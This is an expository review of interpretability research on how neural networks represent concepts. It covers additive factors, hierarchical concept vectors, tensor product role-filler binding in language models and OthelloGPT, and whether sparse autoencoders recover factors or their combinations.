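The theorem concerns a fixed network whose activations feed into linear classifiers, one for each two-valued concept, such as colour or shape. The classifiers learn by gradient descent from a small set of combinations of concept values. The theorem assumes that they then classify every combination correctly, including those absent from training, and that they give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from. Under these conditions, the activation for each combination must be exactly the sum of one vector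 for each of its concept values, and the difference between one concept's two vectors must be at right angles to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

The need for right angles is less obvious than the need for addition. Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where both layouts are perfectly additive:

| | Slanted layout | Right-angled layout |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
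| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

Suppose a classifier learns to tell circles from squares without seeing the red square. Given enough training, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In the slanted layout, the closest examples from different classes are the blue circle at (1, 0) and the blue square at (2, 1), so the boundary runs halfway between them, along x + y = 2. The red square at (1, 1) falls exactly on this line, so the classifier can't tell which shape it is. If the blue square is left out of training instead, the boundary is y = 0.5, which puts all four objects on the correct side.

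In the right-angled layout, the boundary is y = 0.5 whichever object is missing, so the shape classifier does not depend on colour, even if one colour was more common among the squares in its training set. Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that additive vectors at right angles are enough for this kind of generalisation, for concepts with two values.

If concepts vary freely, a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts for linear classifiers to identify every value in every combination. This minimum doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because many values of one concept can share a dimension.

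The requirement that different training sets give identical probabilities is very strict, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation. The theorem also assumes successful generalisation and derives factors from it, so it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce them. Accurate classifiers alone don't imply factoring either, because the proof also needs the condition on different training sets.

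Existing vision models only partly meet the theorem's conditions. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, additive vectors accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that were closer to additive also did better on new combinations of concepts. This correlation supports the theory, but other differences between the models may improve both additivity and performance on new combinations.

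### How training data affects factoring

Whether a network develops factors may depend on how many combinations it has seen. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch while controlling which pairs of concept values appeared in the training data. The classifiers did better on new pairs when the training data covered more values and more pairs, but not when it only added images of the same pairs.

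When the training images had little variety, the networks relied on accidental features of them. With more variety, they learned features that distinguished the concepts but didn't combine additively. They learned additive representations only when the training data covered many combinations of concepts.

Uselis and colleagues proved that when a representation is additive, two combinations per concept value are enough to learn the rest. This is plausible because an additive table for two concepts with n values each has 2n − 1 independent vectors, and two combinations per value provide 2n examples. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations could determine the whole table, as long as they don't split into groups with no colour or shape in common.

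Real datasets may not have enough variety to produce the factors. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs never occur. "Melted apple" and "tiny seat" are among the rare or missing ones. Some missing pairs make little sense, so a model loses nothing by handling them badly, but others are possible. Language models train on much larger text collections with different gaps, and neither paper measured how those gaps affect factoring in these models.

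### Categories inside other categories

The factors described so far can in principle combine freely, but many categories can't because one contains another. All mammals and birds are animals, so a table with "animal" and "plant" as rows and "mammal" and "bird" as columns would have an empty "plant" row.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different sum for these cases. The paper starts from the assumption that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird, or between a dog and a cat. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with this vector.

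The result depends on how one measures angles. As with probes and steering vectors, activations and output vectors don't automatically share a common set of coordinates. Park and colleagues rescale both so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In these coordinates, they proved that the vector for a narrower category is the vector for the broader one plus a part at right angles to it:

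mammal = animal + (what "mammal" adds)

The vector for "mammal" adds a part to the vector for "animal", and "dog" adds another part to "mammal". For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The difference between "mammal" and "bird" is then (0, 1, −1), which is at right angles to "animal". Four alternatives, such as "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish", form the corners of a tetrahedron.

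This would settle how much of the parent's direction a child's direction contains, which Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies leaves open. Each child's own part must be perpendicular to the parent's direction, so the child's direction can be split in only one way.

Park and colleagues tested their account on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into hierarchies. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means a word has the feature and 0 means it doesn't, the remaining words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the remaining words also scored close to 0, so the result reflects meaning, not just the fitting method.

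Right angles are weaker evidence, because unrelated vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles anyway. The difference between "mammal" and "bird" could be at right angles to "animal" for this reason alone. The claim that "mammal" contains a full copy of "animal" is more informative, since unrelated vectors wouldn't have that relationship. But the words used to estimate "mammal" were also animal words, and this overlap may explain some of the similarity.

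The analysis covers only the output step and words that are single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked at intermediate layers and included names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". They studied places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation of an item, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". A map fitted to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, for example, could then be tested on new branches, such as places in Asia and Africa.

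In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the correct parent in 52 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the domain. Sakata and colleagues then used the maps to change the model's answers. For example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation of "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". Such changes made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. Both rates were highest when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand.

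If these models had a common factor for a concept's place in a hierarchy, maps from one domain should work in another. The maps often identified parents fairly well across domains but mostly failed to change the model's answers there. The subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them. Still, the hierarchies had similar overall shapes, which were much closer to one another than to the shapes of noun sets taken from ordinary text.

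Representations in different domains can have similar shapes without sharing components. For example, the circles for days and months needn't share an index. For hierarchies, the features that control the model's answers seem to be largely specific to each domain. The theories explain why separate factors can be useful within a domain, but they don't guarantee that a model will use the same factors in another.

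## The view that concepts are roles bound to fillers

Most of the factors so far describe one thing at a time, such as a date or a city. The meaning of "cat chases dog" also depends on which animal does the chasing. Adding the word vectors loses this information, because "dog chases cat" has the same sum. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs work only when each entity has its own token, so a model that holds a whole sentence in one activation needs another method.

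### Multiplying fillers by roles

Tensor product representations record which word is in which position by multiplying each word (the filler) by its position (the role). Adding them would lose this information. If "cat" is the subject and "dog" is the object, the sum is cat + subject + dog + object, which stays the same when the two words swap roles. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987 and published a longer account in 1990.

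The outer product of two vectors is a matrix whose entries are the products of each entry of one vector with each entry of the other. Suppose "cat" is (2, 5), "dog" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). We can ignore the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The outer product of "cat" and the subject role has the rows (2, 0) and (5, 0). The outer product of "dog" and the object role has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). The sum of these two matrices represents "cat chases dog".

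| | Cat chases dog | Dog chases cat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the animals | (3, 8) | (3, 8) |
| Sum of outer products, first row | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Sum of outer products, second row | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |

Multiplying the matrix by a role vector recovers the filler. For "cat chases dog", the subject role gives (2×1 + 1×0, 5×1 + 3×0) = (2, 5), which is "cat". For "dog chases cat", the same step gives (1, 3), which is "dog".

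With these roles, the matrix keeps the two animals in separate columns. But roles can overlap. If the object role is (1, 1) instead, the matrix for "cat chases dog" has the rows (3, 1) and (8, 3), and multiplying it by the subject role gives (3, 8), the sum of the two animals' vectors. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (2, 5), the vector for cat, because the dot product of (1, −1) with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call this an unbinding vector. As with features in general, the direction that reads a role can differ from the one that writes it. Exact unbinding vectors exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. With fewer dimensions, the fillers can still be approximately recovered.

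A model's activation is a vector rather than a matrix, so researchers who fit tensor products to real activations add a final linear step:

activation = W · flatten(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b

Here f₁ is the first filler and r₁ its role, "flatten" writes the matrix out as one long vector, W maps that vector into the activation space, and b is a constant. Each filler f has one vector that all roles share, and each role r multiplies that vector by its own matrix A(r) to give the filler's contribution. The numerical frame that Juan and colleagues found in Gemma has this form, with the number as the filler and a different rotation and scale for each combination of medium and operation.

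### When the product is only a list of pairs

A tensor product can fit a model's activations even if the model shares nothing between roles. Suppose there are two words and two roles, with "cat" and subject both represented as (1, 0), and "dog" and object both as (0, 1). Each of the four possible pairs then fills a different cell of the matrix. W has a separate column for each cell, so it can assign any vector to "cat as subject" and an unrelated one to "cat as object", which makes the equation a flat list of conjunction features, one for each pair.

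A fit can reproduce any list of pair vectors if the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are roles.

With smaller vectors, the pairs have to share parts. For 80 nouns that can be subjects or objects, a flat list contains 160 unrelated vectors. If the filler vectors have only ten dimensions, ten nouns seen in both roles are generally enough to work out how subject vectors map to object vectors. That map predicts the object vectors of the other 70 nouns from their subject vectors. The shared factors make this prediction possible, and researchers can test it on held-out combinations.

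McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think a language model is unlikely to use a flat list, because it would have to learn a separate entry for every word in every position. The number of entries is a bigger problem for learning than for space. By Garg and colleagues' formula, a much longer list needs only slightly more dimensions, but the model would have to learn each entry from its own examples.

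### Squares and colours in Othello

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model was never given the board state, but earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read it from the model's activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds an opponent's piece. The ordinary probes therefore use 64 × 3 = 192 directions, with nothing connecting the direction for "D4 is empty" to the one for "D5 is empty".

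The new probe learns a vector for each square (the roles), a vector for each of the three states, or "colours" (the fillers), and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for square s having colour c is

score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ · B · f(c)

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, this probe was 99 per cent accurate, the same as the ordinary probes. It had 56,582 parameters, about 57.5 per cent of the ordinary probes' 98,304.

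Most of that saving is possible without sharing squares and colours. A choice among three states needs only two directions, because adding the same number to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Separate probes for the 64 squares therefore need only 128 directions, or 65,536 parameters. The factored probe uses 104 directions and has only about 14 per cent fewer parameters than those separate probes. If the square vectors have 64 dimensions, there is no compression, and Lee and colleagues show that the factored probe is then another way of writing the ordinary probes.

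They also compressed the ordinary probes with singular value decomposition, which assumes nothing about squares or colours. With about as many parameters as the factored probe, the compressed version was only 85 per cent accurate, and it needed one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99 per cent. Dividing the probes into squares and colours seems to suit them better than generic compression. But part of the gap may come from training, because the factored probe was trained for accuracy, while the decomposition only approximated the ordinary probes' weights.

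The ordinary probes can be recovered from the factored one. Multiplying a square vector, a colour vector and the linear map together gives a single direction for that square and colour. With 64 dimensions for squares, these directions were almost identical to those of the independently trained probes, and with 56 they were still very similar.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Lee and colleagues edited its internal representation of the board. To change the colour of a square, they subtracted the outer product of the square and its old colour, added the one with the new colour, and converted the difference back into a change to the activation. They then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions had almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

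However, these edits don't depend on the factoring, because edits with the ordinary probes' directions worked just as well. Lee and colleagues also tried every combination of ten strengths for each test position. The low error rate therefore shows that some strength usually works for each position, but not that one fixed edit works for every position.

One of their controls shows that the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that OthelloGPT's representation is factored. They replaced the model's activations with an artificial code that gave each of the 192 square-colour pairs its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This code is a flat list by construction, yet a factored probe trained on it was also 99 per cent accurate.

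The square vectors are better evidence of shared structure. In the factored probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The numbers of rows and columns between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 per cent for the random code. The model's directions for different squares are therefore related in a way that a flat list wouldn't predict. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a tensor product.

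### One model of subject, verb and object

Zhang and McCoy propose that tensor products explain why several methods for studying language models work. They built 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using every combination of 77 occupations as subject, five verbs and the same 77 occupations as object. They took each sentence's vector from three embedding models. For three language models, they used the last layer's activation at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.

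For each model, they fitted a tensor product with the three roles subject, verb and object. They then constructed four other tools from such fits. Only activation patching needed further training, with a new fit for each layer:

- **An analogy.** Changing "doctor" to "lawyer" as the subject should always add W · flatten((f(lawyer) − f(doctor)) · r(subject)ᵀ), because everything else in the sentence cancels out. The constructed differences predicted the changed sentences at least as well as differences between real activations.
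- **A linear probe.** To find the subject, the probe approximately reverses W, multiplies the result by the subject's unbinding vector, and compares the recovered filler with the list of nouns. On Qwen3-8B, the constructed probes were 98 to 100 per cent accurate, close to ordinary trained probes. On ModernBERT, the subject probe was 90 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent for the trained one.
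- **A sparse autoencoder.** It has one latent for each pair of a role and a filler, such as "subject: actor". In all six models, the constructed latents distinguished sentences with their pair from those without it better than the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. However, the ordinary autoencoder had no labels to learn from.
- **An activation patch.** This is an interchange intervention on a whole activation. Zhang and McCoy calculated the replacement activation from the layer's fit instead of running the model on a second prompt.

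The table shows the R-squared of each model's original fit on new sentences, and how well the constructed autoencoder rebuilt the same model's activations.

| Model | Type | Tensor product | Constructed autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 | 0.98 |
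| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The tensor product leaves 26 to 36 per cent of the variation in the language models unexplained. The autoencoder's higher scores don't explain the remainder, because it calculates the strengths of its latents from the activation that it then rebuilds, while the tensor product uses only the words. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for the 159 possible pairs contain almost all the variation, but fixed vectors for the words predict only 71 per cent of it.

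If training found the best fit, the remainder is interaction, meaning that the model's representation of "doctor" as the subject depends partly on the verb and object. A few very large entries may account for much of the remainder, since such entries are common in language models and affect R-squared disproportionately.

A more basic problem is that the fit has enough dimensions to include 159 unrelated vectors for word-role pairs. The sentences contain 82 different words in three roles, but Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors with 128 or 256 dimensions and role vectors with four. The vector for "doctor as subject" therefore need not share anything with the vector for "doctor as object".

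All four tools would also work with a flat list of pairs. The analogy and the patch each use the difference between two entries, the autoencoder has one latent per entry, and a probe can find which entry is present. All four therefore rely on the contributions of subject, verb and object approximately adding. Their success doesn't show that a noun has the same filler vector in both the subject and object roles.

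### Near-perfect agreement with patching

In the patching experiment, a typical prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". Standard patching copies one token's activation at one layer from one prompt into the other, then measures how much the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy repeated this for every layer and token position in three language models. The effects of their calculated patches correlated with those of standard patches at 0.9998 or higher.

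Zhang and McCoy compared their patches only with standard ones. They don't report a wrong-role control, which would add the difference between "actor" and "linguist" as objects instead of subjects and check that the answer doesn't change in the same way. They also don't report a shuffled control, which would repeat the fit with the nouns randomly reassigned to sentences. Without these controls, the agreement with standard patches doesn't show that their patches depend on having the right roles.

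There are also reasons to expect close agreement without any binding. In early layers, patching works at the subject's token, where the activation depends only on the words read so far, such as "the linguist". A list of 77 vectors, one per noun, could therefore reproduce the standard patch exactly. In late layers, patching works at the last token, where the model is about to output the subject and mainly needs to represent that one noun. The model doesn't need to keep two nouns apart in the same activation at either position. At most other positions, patching presumably has little effect with either method, which also raises the correlation.

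### Pairs left out of the fit

To test whether the pairs share parts, Zhang and McCoy left some of them out of the fit. Seven nouns never appeared as subjects in the fitting data, and seven others never appeared as objects. For the three embedding models, the average R-squared was 0.97 on sentences with familiar pairs and 0.95 on sentences with at least one new pair. This suggests that the fit could largely predict a noun's vector in one role from its vector in the other. But the sentences with new pairs also had a familiar verb and usually a familiar second noun. Without a score for a fit that ignores the new pair, we can't tell how much of the 0.95 depends on that pair.

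They also tested small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's own vector for a sequence with the fitted one, the network still produced the right output for an average of 94 per cent of sequences with new pairs, compared with almost 100 per cent for familiar ones.

They didn't run this test on language models, but McCoy and colleagues did in their 2026 paper. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a list or sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. Then they gave that network fitted vectors instead of real activations, including vectors for words in positions where those words never appeared in the data used for the fit.

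Their baseline accounts for guessing by elimination. If three words are in new positions, a fit can place all the familiar words and then assign the other three at random, which gives the right order one time in six. In the middle layer of each of the seven language models they tested, the fits did substantially better than this baseline.

The result depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to encourage the role and filler vectors to leave some dimensions unused. With the penalty, the fits for three language models got 86 to 90 per cent of the examples with five new pairs right, compared with none without it and less than 1 per cent for elimination. An oversized tensor product can therefore behave like a flat list in practice, even when the model's activations have a shared structure that a smaller tensor product can capture.

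They confirmed this with two artificial networks whose structure they knew. One represented each sequence with a tensor product, and the other had a random vector for every letter in every position. A tensor product fitted both networks very well on familiar pairs. On new pairs, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second. Good performance on familiar pairs, the main evidence behind the four constructed tools, therefore doesn't show whether a network uses shared factors or a list.

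Success on new pairs shows that the language model's vectors follow a regular pattern, but not that the model could handle a truly new combination. McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the fit, so the model could have seen every word in every position during training. They point out that networks often fail on truly new combinations. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may make errors when the word appears as an object. They suggest that networks may develop the shared structure only for combinations they have encountered.

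### When researchers choose the code as well

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the roles and fillers in advance. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, also chose the vectors. Their probe uses a vector symbolic architecture, a type of code that binds vectors by multiplying them and combines the results by adding, much as a tensor product does. Each of 2,996 concepts has a random vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. Binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the result also has 4,096 entries.

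For example, binding (1, −1, −1, 1) to (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying the result by the first vector again recovers the second. Bronzini and colleagues encoded the prompt "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" as Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso, then kept only the sign of each entry. They trained a neural network to turn a language model's activations into these codes. Multiplying the network's output by the vector for "Mexico" should then give a noisy version of "peso".

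If this works, the activations contain enough information to identify the pairs. But Bronzini and colleagues chose a code that uses multiplication, and their network could produce that code from activations structured quite differently. The core method also converts activations into codes but not codes into activations, so it can't test whether changing a pair changes the model's output. Bronzini and colleagues tried a two-way version for steering in a separate experiment.

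Binding by entry-by-entry multiplication doesn't record which vector is the role, since Mexico × peso equals peso × Mexico. McCoy and colleagues note that the major vector symbolic architectures are all special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. For entry-by-entry multiplication, the map keeps only the diagonal of the outer product. A good tensor product fit therefore doesn't show which of these architectures a model resembles.

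### Which roles fit best

Comparing several sets of roles can make the choice between them less arbitrary. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) did this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, which introduced the fitting method. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce sequences of digits, then replaced each network's vectors with fitted ones. For a network that reads from left to right, roles that count from both ends of the sequence preserved more than 99 per cent of the outputs. Roles that count only from the left preserved 87 per cent, and roles that count only from the right preserved 11 per cent. Roles can therefore fail badly even when they contain enough information to identify every sequence.

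Four sentence encoders that predate large language models gave a different result. On three of four language tasks, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other scheme. A tensor product with the same role for every word is just a sum of the word vectors, so a good fit to these encoders was little evidence of binding. On the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, distinct roles made a clear difference for some encoders.

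A single sentence template also makes it hard to tell what a role means. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so "subject" could mean a grammatical role or a position in the sentence. In their 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues varied sentence structure and found that word positions, counted from both ends, fitted the activations at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. Those activations may therefore mostly encode word order rather than who did what to whom.

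For those complex sentences, the network that reconstructs the text was more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real activations it had trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 96 per cent with the fitted vectors and 71 per cent with the real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the tensor product only approximately and that the fit removes the deviations. The deviations make reconstruction less accurate, but the reconstruction network isn't part of GPT-OSS, so GPT-OSS could still use them.

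McCoy and colleagues then tested the language model GPT-OSS directly on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. For each token of the problem, they fitted a tensor product that included that token and all earlier ones, then replaced the real activations at every layer with the fitted vectors. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level. Using plain word positions as roles worked nearly as well on the grammar tasks. When they withheld pairs from these fits, the fits still clearly beat the elimination baseline on every task except arithmetic.

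Edits gave clearer evidence about the roles. Starting with "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. They tested such edits in a task that changes verbs to the present tense, and in 98 per cent of cases GPT-OSS responded as if the adjective had moved. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89 per cent of the time.

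They also compared edits that followed the sentence's grammar with edits that followed only its word order. The grammatical edits usually worked, and the word-order edits usually failed. This comparison is a form of the wrong-role control that the patching experiment lacked. The result suggests that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles in these tasks, even though positions fit better at the full stop.

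These edits changed every later token that was supposed to contain the word. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the word's own token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mainly at its own token, while its role is spread across the tokens that follow.

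## Whether feature discovery finds the factors or their combinations

Researchers chose the roles and fillers when they fitted tensor products, but a sparse autoencoder has to find the parts from activations alone. Its training rewards sparse descriptions, and the sparsest description of an activation doesn't always use the model's factors. If a model represents a red square as "red" plus "square", an autoencoder can use one latent for each or a single latent for the pair, and using the single latent is often sparser.

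### Why sparsity can favour combinations

Suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). Sparse autoencoders usually give every latent a direction of length 1, and many are trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the active latents' strengths. Separate latents for "red" and "square" each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red square" latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is about 30 per cent lower for the single latent. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active latents, of which the "red square" latent uses one and the separate latents use two.

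Pair latents use up more of the dictionary, however. Five colours and three shapes need 8 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 15 if each pair has its own. A small dictionary may have no room for the pairs, so enlarging it can lead it to learn pairs instead of factors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* predicted this preference for pairs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related problem, usually called absorption, in which a general latent stays in the dictionary but stops responding wherever a more specific latent can replace it.

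The incentive is weaker if the parts also occur alone, as in the "sidewalktree" example from Peng and colleagues. Factor values are a harder case because they never occur alone. Every coloured shape has both a colour and a shape, and "second" always comes with a category, such as months or weekdays.

### A dispute about a toy model

In 2024, researchers tested the argument on a network small enough to draw. It compressed four features into two dimensions. We can call the features two colours and two shapes, and every input had one of each. The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

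In the first version, the colour and shape in an input always had the same strength. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the network's two-dimensional activations, and most latents pointed along the diagonals, so they represented coloured shapes instead of individual colours or shapes. Changing the learning rate and the strength of the penalty didn't fix this.

Readers objected that the autoencoders may have been right to learn the pairs. If colour and shape always have equal strength, every activation lies on one of the two diagonals, and nothing in the data identifies the original axes, which the researchers chose but never gave to the autoencoder. One of the researchers agreed that, in the first version, the pairs were the dataset's real features, but still thought it would be a problem if autoencoders couldn't recover the underlying features, since people use them to do that.

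In the second version, which is harder to dismiss, the two strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square. The autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly. A uniformly filled square varies equally in every direction, so one reader was mistaken in replying that the diagonals are also its principal directions. But the L1 penalty does favour the diagonals. If the strengths are a and b, each between 0 and 1, the penalty for latents along the original axes is a + b, which averages 1. For four latents along the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94.

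The second dataset does contain evidence for the original axes. The strengths of the colour and the shape are independent, while the strengths along the two diagonals depend on each other. A method that looked for independent strengths could use this difference, but the L1 penalty does not.

In a third version, three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. The same calculation favours the original axes, at 0.63 against 0.77 for the diagonals. The autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably, so the remaining failures probably came from training rather than the penalty. Penalising latents for pointing in similar directions didn't help either, which is unsurprising because the four diagonals are just as far apart as the four original directions.

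### Breaking latents into smaller ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for combined latents in autoencoders trained on language models. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it held information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. If a latent made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already in the smaller autoencoder. Some duplicates resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

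They then trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, to break such latents into parts. It took the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 autoencoder's dictionary as inputs and reconstructed each from about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

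To check whether these parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents with those latents' directions and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many entries in the large dictionary are therefore approximate sums of entries in a small one.

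The approximation is rough, since the meta-latents accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. The rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A latent can also be correct and still share a part with others. In Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, the vector for "mammal" contains a full copy of the vector for "animal", so a correct "mammal" latent would also break into smaller parts. This is one way to reconcile the meta-SAE results with the finding by Peng and colleagues that many latents in small dictionaries reappear in every larger one.

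In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to prevent combined latents from forming by training the two autoencoders together and penalising the main one whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. In GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6 per cent, but it also increased the squared reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. A stronger penalty made the latents more correlated than they were with no penalty. Levinson suggests that it forced apart directions that shared real structure.

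Levinson's examples also show that a basic feature is hard to define. An ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the word "too", and the penalised one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". He counts this as progress because the two senses are different. But if the model represents each use as the word "too" plus a sense, both new latents are combinations, and the original latent was closer to a factor.

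### New combinations of familiar concepts

Conjunction latents should do the most harm when a combination is new. An autoencoder with latents for "red circle" and "blue square" has no suitable latent for a red square. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders and linear probes on new combinations, using artificial activations so that the true concepts were known. Each activation was the sum of a few concept directions, each scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1. The directions were random, and there were more concepts than dimensions.

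The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. That concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The second-half concepts also occurred in training, but never with the first concept, so only the pairings were new.

An invented example shows why a linear probe can fail this test. Suppose three concepts have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and at most two are active at once. The training data pair A with B and B with C, but never A with C.

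| Active concepts | Activation | Reading of the probe (1, 0) | Is A above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 A + 0.6 B (training) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.6 B + 0.7 C (training) | (−0.7, −0.1) | −0.7 | No |
| 0.8 A + 0.6 C (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | Yes |

The probe makes no mistakes in training because it reads A's exact strength when A appears with B and zero or less when A is absent. In the new case, C cancels most of A, and the probe gives the wrong answer. No linear probe can get every case right, because it would have to ignore both B and C, which together span the plane. The activation (0.2, −0.6) still determines the answer, because only 0.8 of A and 0.6 of C can produce it if strengths can't be negative and at most two concepts are active. Finding this solution takes a nonlinear step.

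The activation is a weighted sum of the three concepts' directions, so the concepts are linearly encoded, but they aren't linearly readable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use Garg and colleagues' results to show how large this difference could be in a language model. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while linear probes need about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors that the theory doesn't determine. In the simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise the 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

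The simulations included a nonlinear method called FISTA. For each activation, it starts with every concept at zero and repeatedly adjusts all the strengths until a sparse set of them reproduces the activation. A sparse autoencoder instead estimates the strengths in a single step, using an encoder learned from the training data. When FISTA had the true concept directions, it got about 97 per cent of the new combinations right, even with 10,000 concepts, so the new combinations are solvable in principle.

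Researchers who study a real model don't know the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore also tested a classical form of dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and improving its estimate of the directions. With 100 concepts, ten of them active at once, and 47 dimensions, this method reached 88 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 68 per cent for a linear probe. Every autoencoder did worse than the probe. A hundred times more training data barely helped two of the three autoencoder designs and made the third worse.

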